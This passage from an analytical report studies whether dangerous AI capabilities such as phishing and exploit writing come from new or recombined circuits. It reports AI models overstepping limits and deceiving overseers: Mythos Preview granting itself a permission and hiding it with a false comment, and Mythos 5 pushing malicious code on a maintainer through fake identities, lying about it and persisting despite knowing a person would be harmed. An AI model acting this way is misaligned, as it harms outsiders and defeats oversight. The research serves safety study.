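**Prose and style.** Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes verse. Features for possible rhyming words were active before the model began a line, and when the researchers suppressed or replaced them, the model wrote a different line. A letter also requires planning, but over hundreds of tokens instead of a dozen. For style, Konen and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over texts in one style and subtracted the average for other texts. Adding the resulting direction to the model's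 activations shifted its output towards that style. The styles were broad, such as Shakespeare's, and imitating a particular coworker may take more than a single direction.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to read a chat model's internal assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Changing these assumptions changed the model's answers, so the model was using them.

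Prakash and colleagues (2025) went further and traced a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave the model stories in which two characters each filled a container, sometimes without seeing what the other did, and asked what one of them believed a container held. The model marks each character, container and content with its order in the story. To answer, it uses the marks for the character and the container to look back and fetch the matching content. Patching these marks changed the answers as this explanation predicts.

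This circuit, found in a fairly large model, tracks what other people believe, but the stories explicitly include all the information the model needs. The writer of a phishing email has to guess what a stranger believes and would doubt, and we don't know whether the same circuit could do that.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on conversations in which one speaker tried to persuade another. The probes could identify the point at which the listener was persuaded, the listener's personality, and the speaker's rhetorical strategy. So the model represented these things when it read a conversation, but probes alone can't show whether it uses the same representations when it writes persuasive text.

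The mover heads in GPT-2's name task and the Llama circuit for objects in boxes both retrieve the detail needed to complete a sentence. Deciding which details about a person would make a false story believable is a different task, and researchers have not traced a circuit for it.

**Deception.** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell honest from deceptive answers in Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article in Transformer, describes similar evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from Anthropic. The model inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked and then covered its tracks, with a comment claiming that it was only tidying up. Internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were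 active at the time. Because the task didn't involve phishing, these representations seem to concern hiding things in general. Readiness to deceive has more effect on whether a model uses its skill than on how much skill it has.

No published work has traced a circuit for writing phishing text in any model. Researchers have found some of the ingredients, mostly in different models, but nobody has shown that a single model has all six skills as separate parts.

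### The scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to an explanation in 2024. They broke down the activations in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet into up to 34 million features, one of which was active when the model read scam emails. The model normally refused to write such an email, but it drafted one when the researchers strengthened this feature enough.

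This experiment is better evidence about refusal than about skill. If refusal blocks an ability the model already has, strengthening the feature may only have removed that block. The researchers also didn't test the draft on readers. And since the features all came from one layer, the result doesn't show how the model detected that an email was a scam. A feature for scams could be new, detecting something no earlier feature did, or it could combine older features for urgency, requests for money and implausible claims.

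The feature has a harmless use, because a model that warns people about scams has to recognise them. Recognising scams and writing them may therefore share parts of the network. The 2023 trial offers a hint that a model can contain relevant information without using it. Heiding and colleagues gave four chat models 20 emails, four of which GPT-4 had written for phishing. When asked for the intention of each email, the best model, Claude, identified only one of those four as malicious. When asked how suspicious each email was, it identified all four. With so few emails this is only an illustration, but the network was the same both times and only the question had changed. A model might likewise contain information about what makes a pretext implausible and fail to use it when writing one.

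### Two stories about the same improvement

Suppose again that an earlier model writes clumsy scam emails and its successor writes emails that people act on.

In the recombination story, the earlier model already has every part it needs. It can write a polished letter from a bank, infer from a profile that someone has just started a new job, and judge whether an excuse sounds believable. But when someone asks for a scam email, it imitates the scams in its pretraining text, many of which are clumsy. Later training makes two changes:

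1. The request now activates the circuits for professional letters, which is a changed trigger.
2. The model's guesses about the reader now influence its choice of pretext, which is a new connection.

If the model also writes notes about the reader before it starts the message, it does some of the work in steps, using its notes as input for the message. None of this requires training on phishing, since practice at writing sales letters or explaining things to pupils could teach the same skills.

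Under the new-circuit explanation, the earlier model can estimate how believable a pretext is to people in general and infer what a particular person is like, but it has no features that represent how well a given pretext suits a given person. Training creates these features. They respond to combinations of pretext and target, they influence the whole email from the greeting to the request, and no harmless task uses them.

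The difference matters because of how readers vary. The table gives invented response rates for two kinds of reader, in equal numbers.

| | First kind of reader | Second kind of reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Pretext B | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Suppose that a model scores each pretext by adding two separate judgements:

score = *a*(pretext) + *b*(reader)

The term *b* is the same for both pretexts, so the model ranks them in the same order for everybody. It sends everyone the same one, and 20% of readers respond. To do better, it needs a term for the combination:

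score = *a*(pretext) + *b*(reader) + *c*(pretext, reader)

Now it can send A to the first kind of reader and B to the second, and 30% respond. The term *c* is the joint representation in the new-part story. Real readers seem to differ in this way. When Heiding and colleagues asked participants why they had or hadn't clicked, the answers often contradicted one another, and cues that put one person off persuaded another.

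Even if effective phishing needs *c*, *c* may not be new. Recommending a book, choosing an example for a pupil and writing a job application all depend on how well a message suits a person. Pretraining therefore favors a general version of *c*, which the successor would only have to apply to pretexts. By the description-length criterion, a version for phishing is a new part only if defining it from scratch takes fewer bits than adapting the general one.

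The new features are even less likely to be useful only for harmful tasks. A phishing filter, for example, also has to judge whether a message suits its recipient suspiciously well. I find it hard to see why ordinary pretraining would produce features that only a scammer could use. Training that rewarded a model for deceiving simulated readers might produce them, because a feature with no other use could still raise the reward.

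So recombination seems the more plausible explanation at present, mainly because every skill on the list is useful for harmless writing, and old skills combined with better information could explain all the improvement seen in the trials. But this argument rests on what training would probably favour, and only an experiment examining the internals of both models could confirm the explanation.

### A frontier model that tried to persuade real people

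In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents had tried to manipulate real people during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, but had not told the agents to deceive anyone.

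We can learn almost nothing from this about how persuasive Mythos 5 is by the definition used for the trials, because there was no comparison group and the main attempt failed. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The incident suggests how a model might keep track of its readers' doubts. The Record, a news site, reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent claimed it had been included by accident. It also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look like independent feedback. AISI learned about the timing from the model's written reasoning, so the model did at least some of its planning about what people would believe in writing. This is consistent with recombined circuits but doesn't rule out new ones, because a written plan doesn't reveal which features produced each step.

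AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), relied on the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions and simulated replays of the incident, rather than looking for such features. In the replays, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person.

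Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3%. These rates measure readiness to attack, and the later model is unlikely to have lost the skill. When it held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, though the researchers can't rule out that it behaved better because it suspected a test.

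Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise examines what the behaviour reveals about the model's alignment, not how the model composes a persuasive message. Anthropic had already analysed Mythos 5's activations in a separate incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while stating that its surroundings were simulated. The analysis weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Similar methods could in principle show what a model represents about a reader while it writes to them.

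## Where the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview came from

Hacking is easier to measure than phishing because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented dangerous capability to appear in a frontier model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, largely because of this ability.

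### What the model could do

Hacking a program involves finding a flaw and then exploiting it, which means using the flaw to gain control of the program. Earlier models were fairly good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. On a larger set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

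AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

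By the definition in this report, exploiting flaws is an emergent capability, because it was near zero in earlier models and present in Mythos Preview. It is less clear that the model improved as sharply at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Companies also found many more flaws after the model's release, but they were spending much more to find them.

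Epoch AI also says that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and much weaker than the released model. Much of the ability therefore seems to have developed after that checkpoint.

### Two accounts of the training

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because repairing a difficult bug, like exploiting one, requires understanding unfamiliar code, working out how it behaves in unusual cases, and testing one idea after another. But outsiders can't check the explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes its unusually large general gains to specific advances by human researchers,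 but the company withholds the details.

In the same month, an outside commentator without inside information offered a rival account, explicitly as speculation. The commentator suggested that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on cyber tasks, using reinforcement learning. Hacking suits this method well because success is easy to check and there is plenty of real software to practise on. Anthropic also already had the infrastructure for training models on coding tasks. The pattern of scores supports this account too, since the model improved enormously at hacking, considerably at software engineering and less in most other areas, and targeted training tends to produce this kind of spike.

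The spike is weaker evidence than it looks. If exploiting a flaw requires more skills at once than ordinary programming does, the *p*^*k* formula implies that the success rate for exploits will rise more steeply even when every skill improves equally. Other observations would better distinguish the two accounts.

| Observation | Expected if general gains were the cause | Expected if direct training was the cause |
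|---|---|---|
| A model with equal general ability but no cyber training | It exploits flaws about as well | It exploits flaws much less well |
| A smaller model with intensive cyber training | It stays well behind | It comes close |
| Checkpoints from a single training run | Exploitation improves along with coding and reasoning | Exploitation improves once the cyber tasks begin |

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, nearly provides the first observation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model was not specifically trained for cyber tasks. On many general tests it matched or beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In a test on open-source software reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80% of the time. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

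General gains thus seem enough to find flaws, but not to exploit them as well as Mythos 5 does. This makes direct training a more likely part of the explanation, though 4 and 13 are small numbers. Size could also matter, since Opus 5 may well be smaller than Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the model at half the price of Anthropic's top public model. The comparison also can't show how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. The company may have added cyber training only for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 scores only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

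Both accounts could be partly right. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes got around security restrictions to finish a task. While monitoring training, Anthropic had already seen loosely similar cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its developers didn't intend. Some of these episodes may have given the model unplanned practice at hacking. Even if they made up only one attempt in 10,000, a training run with 100 million attempts would contain 10,000 of them. However, if most of them relied on the same few simple tricks, they would have made the model more inclined to break rules without making it much more skilled.

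Both accounts leave open whether the circuits are new or recombined. General training could build a new part that helps with all kinds of code. Direct training on hacking could just teach the model when to use parts it already had, as Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on mathematics does. We could not tell which happened even from a complete list of Anthropic's training tasks.

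### Where models get stuck

Scores on the separate steps of an exploit are more informative, because they show which step the earlier models failed at. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into five tiers containing 16 capabilities that a program can check. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model saw the patch that repairs it and had three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action.

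V8 has a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain damage. A model must first reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw. After that it can gain limited control inside the sandbox, then control outside it, and finally the ability to run any code it chooses. The table shows how often models that completed one step also completed the next. It pools results from the four strongest public models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

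| Step | Four public models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| From reaching the faulty code to triggering the flaw | 95 of 163 (58%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| From triggering the flaw to limited control inside the sandbox | 51 of 95 (54%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |
| From limited control to control outside the sandbox | 2 of 51 (4%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| From control outside the sandbox to running its own code | 0 of 2 | 18 of 21 (86%) |

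All nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, and each triggered at least a few flaws. Cheng and colleagues note that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws, or 21 counting a second set of attempts in which the testers' software sent it extra prompts. It succeeded in both sets on only 13 flaws, so it was not reliable even on flaws it could exploit.

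Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had limited control, or 60%, so this was the hardest step for it, as it was for the other models. Lee and Brumley describe the step as almost automatic for Mythos Preview, but they count only the 21 flaws where it got out. This was also the step where Mythos Preview improved most over the other models. Multiplied skills, a newly learned part or longer persistence could each explain that improvement.

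Suppose first that no single skill is new. Triggering a flaw takes one skill, which works 58% of the time in the public models and 90% in Mythos Preview. Getting out of the sandbox takes six skills of the same quality. The public models would get out 0.58^6 = 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 0.90^6 = 53%, which is close to the observed 60%. The number six is chosen to match the 4%, so only the 53% is a prediction, and the two rates also come from different sets of flaws. Still, the calculation shows that a sharp rise at one step doesn't require anything new.

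Alternatively, getting out of the sandbox may depend on one skill that the public models almost entirely lacked. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's Firefox tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the testers removed the two most exploitable flaws. From a few transcripts, the testers suspected that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise these two as the most promising but couldn't develop them, and that without them it spent its time on flaws it could handle. If so, the earlier model could already choose a target but lacked a skill needed later. But a single missing skill doesn't explain why Mythos Preview also did much better at triggering flaws. The skill also wasn't completely absent elsewhere, since GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox on two flaws. Even a skill that was missing before could come from a new connection between old parts.

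The third possibility is that Mythos Preview keeps working productively for longer. It needed an average of 206 turns to get out of the sandbox. A model with a 1% chance of losing its way on each turn gets through 60 turns 55% of the time, but through 206 turns only 13% of the time. Cutting the risk to 0.2% raises these figures to 89% and 66%. A small gain in reliability could therefore make long tasks possible without adding any hacking skill.

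But persistence alone doesn't explain the table well. Mythos Preview needed about 139 turns on average to gain limited control, so getting out took roughly another 70. At a 1% risk per turn, about half of the public models' attempts should have lasted through those extra turns, far more than 4%. To explain the difference, the risk would have to grow as the record of past work got longer. That is possible, because the main test did nothing to shorten the record. Lee and Brumley also found that failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so the models weren't running out of turns. But a model that gives up or goes in circles would also stop early.

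The extra prompts are a better test of persistence. They told a model to continue if it stopped early, and to submit its work if it had gone 50 turns without doing so. With them, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it got out of the sandbox on one instead of two. With OpenAI's own agent software, which manages the record of past work, it gained limited control on 20 flaws and got out of the sandbox on one, where it did go on to run its own code. Help with persistence therefore let GPT-5.5 gain limited control more often, but not get out of the sandbox more often. This leaves multiplied skills and a missing skill as the better explanations, and the scores don't clearly favour either.

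Whichever is right, the model may do much of the combining by chaining steps through text, since it writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, often for more than a hundred turns.

### What researchers have seen inside models

No published study has traced how any frontier model exploits a flaw. Anthropic has examined the activations of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but mainly to find out whether the models were aware of breaking rules or hiding something. For example, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressions while it takes them.

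The closest circuit study, *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026), examines how a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, finds flaws in code. It tested the model on 472 pieces of code, half of which contained a flaw. It reports that certain attention heads respond to safe coding patterns, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads stay inactive. Switching off 20 neurons in one layer halved the model's accuracy on vulnerable code, and removing another layer entirely cut that accuracy from 100% to 6%.

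If this explanation is right, the model finds flaws with a skill that is useful for all programming, which would fit recombination. The ablations are weaker support than they seem, because removing a whole layer can disrupt almost any task, and a damaged model that called everything safe would score close to zero on vulnerable code. The main advance in Mythos Preview was in exploiting flaws, so a circuit for spotting them would explain little of that advance even if Mythos Preview had the same circuit.

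### Forecasting a danger from its ingredients

If dangerous capabilities come from recombining existing components, evaluators may be able to anticipate them. The components all exist before the capability does, so evaluators could measure each one in today's models, estimate how well they will work together, and predict when the combination will become reliable. If a capability depended on a new component, evaluators could get no warning from testing the old ones until the new one had formed.

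AISI's simulated attack shows how such a forecast might work. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that a run ends at its first failure. Then

average number of steps completed = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

chance of finishing = *p*³²

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which implies that *p* is about 0.953 and that the model should finish 22% of the time, but it finished none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a 46% chance of finishing, and it finished 30% of the time. Both forecasts are too high, perhaps because the later steps are harder, though with only ten attempts per model this could also be chance. Still, an evaluator who knew only the average for Opus 4.6 would have correctly concluded that a complete attack was close.

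Forecasts of exploitation have been less successful. Mythos Preview beat the trend by seven months, so simple extrapolation underestimated it. Experts misjudged it too. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which experienced researchers expected a flaw to yield much less than Mythos Preview achieved with it. In one case, the model carried out an approach that Lee and another specialist had discussed and dismissed as too complex to carry out reliably, even though both knew all of its components.

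Forecasting is difficult partly because multiplication magnifies small errors. If a task needs 20 skills, the success rate is 4% when each skill works 85% of the time and 12% when each works 90% of the time. An evaluator who misjudged each skill by five percentage points would therefore misjudge the success rate by a factor of three. The evaluator must also estimate the probability that the model can combine the skills at all, which can be low even when each skill works well, as in Yuan and colleagues' string-editing experiment.

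A broader objection is that there are too many combinations of skills to test. A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Evaluators can avoid this problem by starting from a known danger and identifying the skills it requires, as ExploitBench does. This works for exploits because human specialists worked out the steps long ago, but it would miss a dangerous combination that nobody has thought of.

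An accurate forecast wouldn't prove that the ability came from recombined circuits either, since new circuits can also develop gradually. The tiers of ExploitBench are outcomes, so evaluators can extrapolate from them without knowing which circuits produce them.

The most practical objection is that the ingredients are ordinary and useful. An alarm set to go off when a model first gained limited control inside the sandbox would have gone off for six of the nine models, but only one of those six could regularly complete an exploit. Lee and Brumley would not regard the other five as false alarms, since they expect public models to close the gap. But a developer that held back every such model would hold back most of the best programming assistants. Anthropic instead restricted particular uses of Opus 5. Its safeguards let the model look for flaws in source code, which helps people who maintain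 software, but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it.

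## Which experiments would tell the two explanations apart

Six kinds of experiment could help show whether a capability depends on a new part, a new connection or a changed trigger. None settles the question alone, because more than one explanation can fit the same result. They work best on two checkpoints from the same training run, one from before the model gained the capability and one from after.

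### The order in which parts appear

The first test is to track the features behind a capability through training. Suppose effective scam emails need a feature for urgency, one for a bank's tone and one for how well a pretext suits the reader. If the third feature appears just before the emails improve, it may be a new part. If all three existed long before, but the third only then begins to affect what the model writes, training has added a connection. If the three already worked together in sales letters and the only change is that they start to become active on requests for scams, training has changed what triggers them.

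However, a feature and a capability that appear at the same checkpoint may both result from something else. Also, if a capability depends on four features and researchers track only three, they may find all three in the early checkpoint and wrongly conclude that nothing new was needed. They may even seem to find a feature that isn't there, because, as Kendiukhov notes, a powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model.

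### Crosscoders

Crosscoders help with incomplete lists, because they search for features without being told what to look for. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns one set of features for two or more models or checkpoints. For each token, it reads the activations of both models at a chosen layer and computes a single strength for each feature. It then rebuilds each model's activations from the active features, using a separate direction for each feature in each model:

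earlier model's activations ≈ sum of (strength of feature × its direction in the earlier model)

later model's activations ≈ sum of (strength of feature × its direction in the later model)

A direction of zero length adds nothing, so the lengths indicate which model has the feature:

share in later model = length in later model / (length in earlier model + length in later model)

A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the later one does.

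In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Many features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and others gradually, and most then persisted. In the larger model, previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue repeated text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. We would expect this order if induction builds on the previous-token features, but the order alone doesn't prove that it does.

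The dates also depend on whether researchers track attention heads or crosscoder features. Step 10,000 in Pythia is about 20 billion tokens into training, but the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in other models had formed by 5 billion. A head may start working well before a crosscoder on one middle layer detects the corresponding feature.

New features don't always bring new abilities. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia's accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from near chance to above 90%. Features for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical classes, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy then levelled off, but new features that affected the answers kept appearing until the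 end of training. A feature that appears along with a dangerous capability may also have little to do with it, so researchers need to test the feature's effect on that capability too.

Crosscoders can also compare models that share no training history, as when a company trains a successor from scratch. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. It found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and features for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Strengthening these features shifted the models' answers toward the corresponding views.

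### Features that only look new

A feature that seems exclusive to the later model may exist in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways this can happen when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Training the original crosscoders penalizes the length of every direction they use. If a feature is weak in the base model, shrinking its direction there to zero can lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, so the base model appears to lack the feature. The crosscoder may also rebuild the same concept in the base model from a different combination of features.

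To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated what multiple of it best explained the activations of each model:

ratio = best multiple for base model / best multiple for chat model

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The researchers calculated the ratio separately for what the crosscoder rebuilt and what it missed. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder classed as chat-only failed this check. Most passed with a newer design, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length. The features that passed included ones for false statements by the user and for harmful requests.

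Crosscoders can also miss features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that the usual design favours shared features, because a feature that serves both models reduces the error on both. They therefore reserved some features for each model. On artificial data in which 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false ones. The number of "new" features a crosscoder finds therefore depends partly on its design.

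A more serious limitation for this question is that Minder and colleagues, as they acknowledge, cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. A crosscoder assigns each feature a single strength per token, shared by both models. If an old urgency feature starts to respond to requests for scams, the two models differ on those requests, and the crosscoder may represent the difference as a feature that only the later model has. Researchers could check whether the supposedly new feature points in almost the same direction as an old one. If it does, later layers probably treat the two alike, and it is more likely that the old feature now responds to different text.

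### Moving pieces of a later checkpoint into an earlier one

Researchers can test what an earlier checkpoint was missing by transplanting parts of a later checkpoint's computation into it. Baherwani and colleagues did this kind of experiment when they moved attention patterns between neighbouring checkpoints. If the capability needs only a new connection, transplanting the later checkpoint's attention pattern should close most of the performance gap, because the earlier checkpoint already has everything else. If the capability needs a new part, transplanting the pattern should help little unless researchers also transplant that part's output.

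If training only changed what triggers an existing circuit, the earlier checkpoint should be able to write a better scam email without anything from the later one. To test this, researchers could take an internal value from the earlier checkpoint's run on a sales letter, where the circuit is active, and insert it into the same checkpoint's run on a request for a scam email. If the email improves, the circuit was already there.

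In a related experiment, Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features from the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. A test of recombination has to keep the earlier model's layers, but here the remaining layers came from the chat model, so we can't tell whether the base model's own layers could have used these features.

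Patching also creates combinations of values that never occur in normal use. An inserted value might be unusually large or conflict with the values around it. The model could then produce the right word by a route that it never normally takes. One control is to insert values of similar size from unrelated prompts, which should not produce the right word. Another is to move the earlier checkpoint's value into the later one, which should remove the capability.

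A failed transplant is ambiguous too, because two checkpoints may represent the same thing in different directions. Ge and colleagues found that the directions of most features turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. A value from after the turn would mean little in a checkpoint from before it, even if both had the feature. A crosscoder can translate between the checkpoints because it learns each feature's direction in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to translate a direction for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, from Llama to Qwen, where it had a very similar effect.

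### Ablating parts found on harmless tasks

In the third test, researchers identify the parts of the model that matter for harmless tasks. Without changing that list, they predict how much ablating those parts will hurt performance on the dangerous task. For example, ablating a few attention heads might lower the model's success rate at writing persuasive sales letters from 0.9 to 0.6. If writing scam emails depends on the same skill, and a task's success rate is the product of the success rates of the skills it requires, then the success rate for scam emails should also fall by about a third.

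A new connection and a changed trigger both predict this loss. If the model used a new part for scams in place of the old one, the loss would be much smaller, and ablating some other component should make the model worse at writing scams but not sales letters. Finding such a component wouldn't prove that the part is new, though, because removing the weights that Orgad and colleagues targeted had roughly this effect, and those weights probably reflect a changed trigger.

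In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) showed that predictions can carry over from one task to another. They chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. They warn that a drop in accuracy after ablation may reflect general disruption, so they also patched the heads to see whether the model's preference moved in the expected direction.

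Backup components cause the opposite problem, because they hide the loss. Suppose ablating head A lowers the score by 5 points and ablating head B lowers it by 3, but ablating both lowers it by 40. Each head compensated for the loss of the other. Ablating parts in groups can reveal this, as can holding later parts at their normal values so that they can't compensate.

Backups can also distort a comparison between checkpoints. If the later checkpoint has gained a backup for an old part, ablating the old part will do less damage than it did in the earlier checkpoint. The model could then appear to have replaced its old method with a new one, even though it had only copied a part of the old one.

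Even a perfect ablation result doesn't show when a part formed, so we also need to look for the part in the earlier checkpoint.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A comparison between checkpoints can also fail because several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this with copying circuits, and they cite work on toy models in which researchers listed every candidate explanation and found that several different circuits met the usual criteria. So if a search finds a head in the later checkpoint's circuit but not in the earlier one's, the difference may come from chance or the search method.

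Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. To support a claim about a new part, researchers should also try to find a good circuit that excludes that part. If they succeed, the model has another way to produce the behaviour, and the supposedly new part may be unnecessary.

Researchers could also test the whole procedure on cases with known answers. They could teach one copy of a model an invented cipher, which should require new circuits, and teach another copy to use an existing skill whenever a code word appears, which should require only a changed trigger. If the procedure can't distinguish these two cases, we shouldn't trust its results on phishing.

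### Withholding a combination

In the fourth test, researchers train a model on each skill that a task requires but never on the skills together. If only the trigger is missing, a prompt to combine the skills should be enough. If the model lacks a general way to connect skills, it should fail at first but improve after practising other combinations. If it needs a part specific to this combination, only practice on the combination itself should help. The string-editing model of Yuan and colleagues fits the second pattern, since practice at combining some functions helped it combine others.

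However, failure doesn't prove that the model needs a new kind of computation. As with two-hop recall, the model may contain both facts but store one in the wrong layer, in which case it needs only a copy of a part it already has.

Success can also be misleading, because it is hard to withhold anything completely from a large collection of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. Some of those documents contained short French phrases. Phishing would be even harder to withhold, since many advertisements and begging letters tailor a message to its reader. A model that wrote good scam emails without seeing any might have learned the combination from these.

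### Removing a topic from the training data

The fifth test is to remove a whole topic from the training data. If a capability depends on facts that appear only in text about that topic, the parts of the model that store those facts will never form. If the model can assemble the capability from general skills, removing the topic should not weaken it much for long. If the removed text only taught the model when to use its skills, a little fine-tuning should restore the capability.

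O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Deep Ignorance* for biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those used in the main part of training. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last stage.

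The models trained on filtered data did badly on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning on the missing topic for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By contrast, a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. This suggests those safeguards leave the knowledge in place, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

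However, the filtered models could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt. They could still read and apply biological facts in general, and lacked mainly the facts themselves. This is good evidence that some dangerous capabilities depend on specific knowledge, which a model must store in new circuits, while the skill of using that knowledge has a different source.

Rathi and Radford found a similar dependence on specific text when they removed medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The figure was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents instead. The effect grew with model size, so the larger models did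 not make up for the missing medicine by reasoning from the biology that remained.

According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it is an open question whether the results from language models apply to biological models. Developers have nevertheless already left viral data out of the training of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

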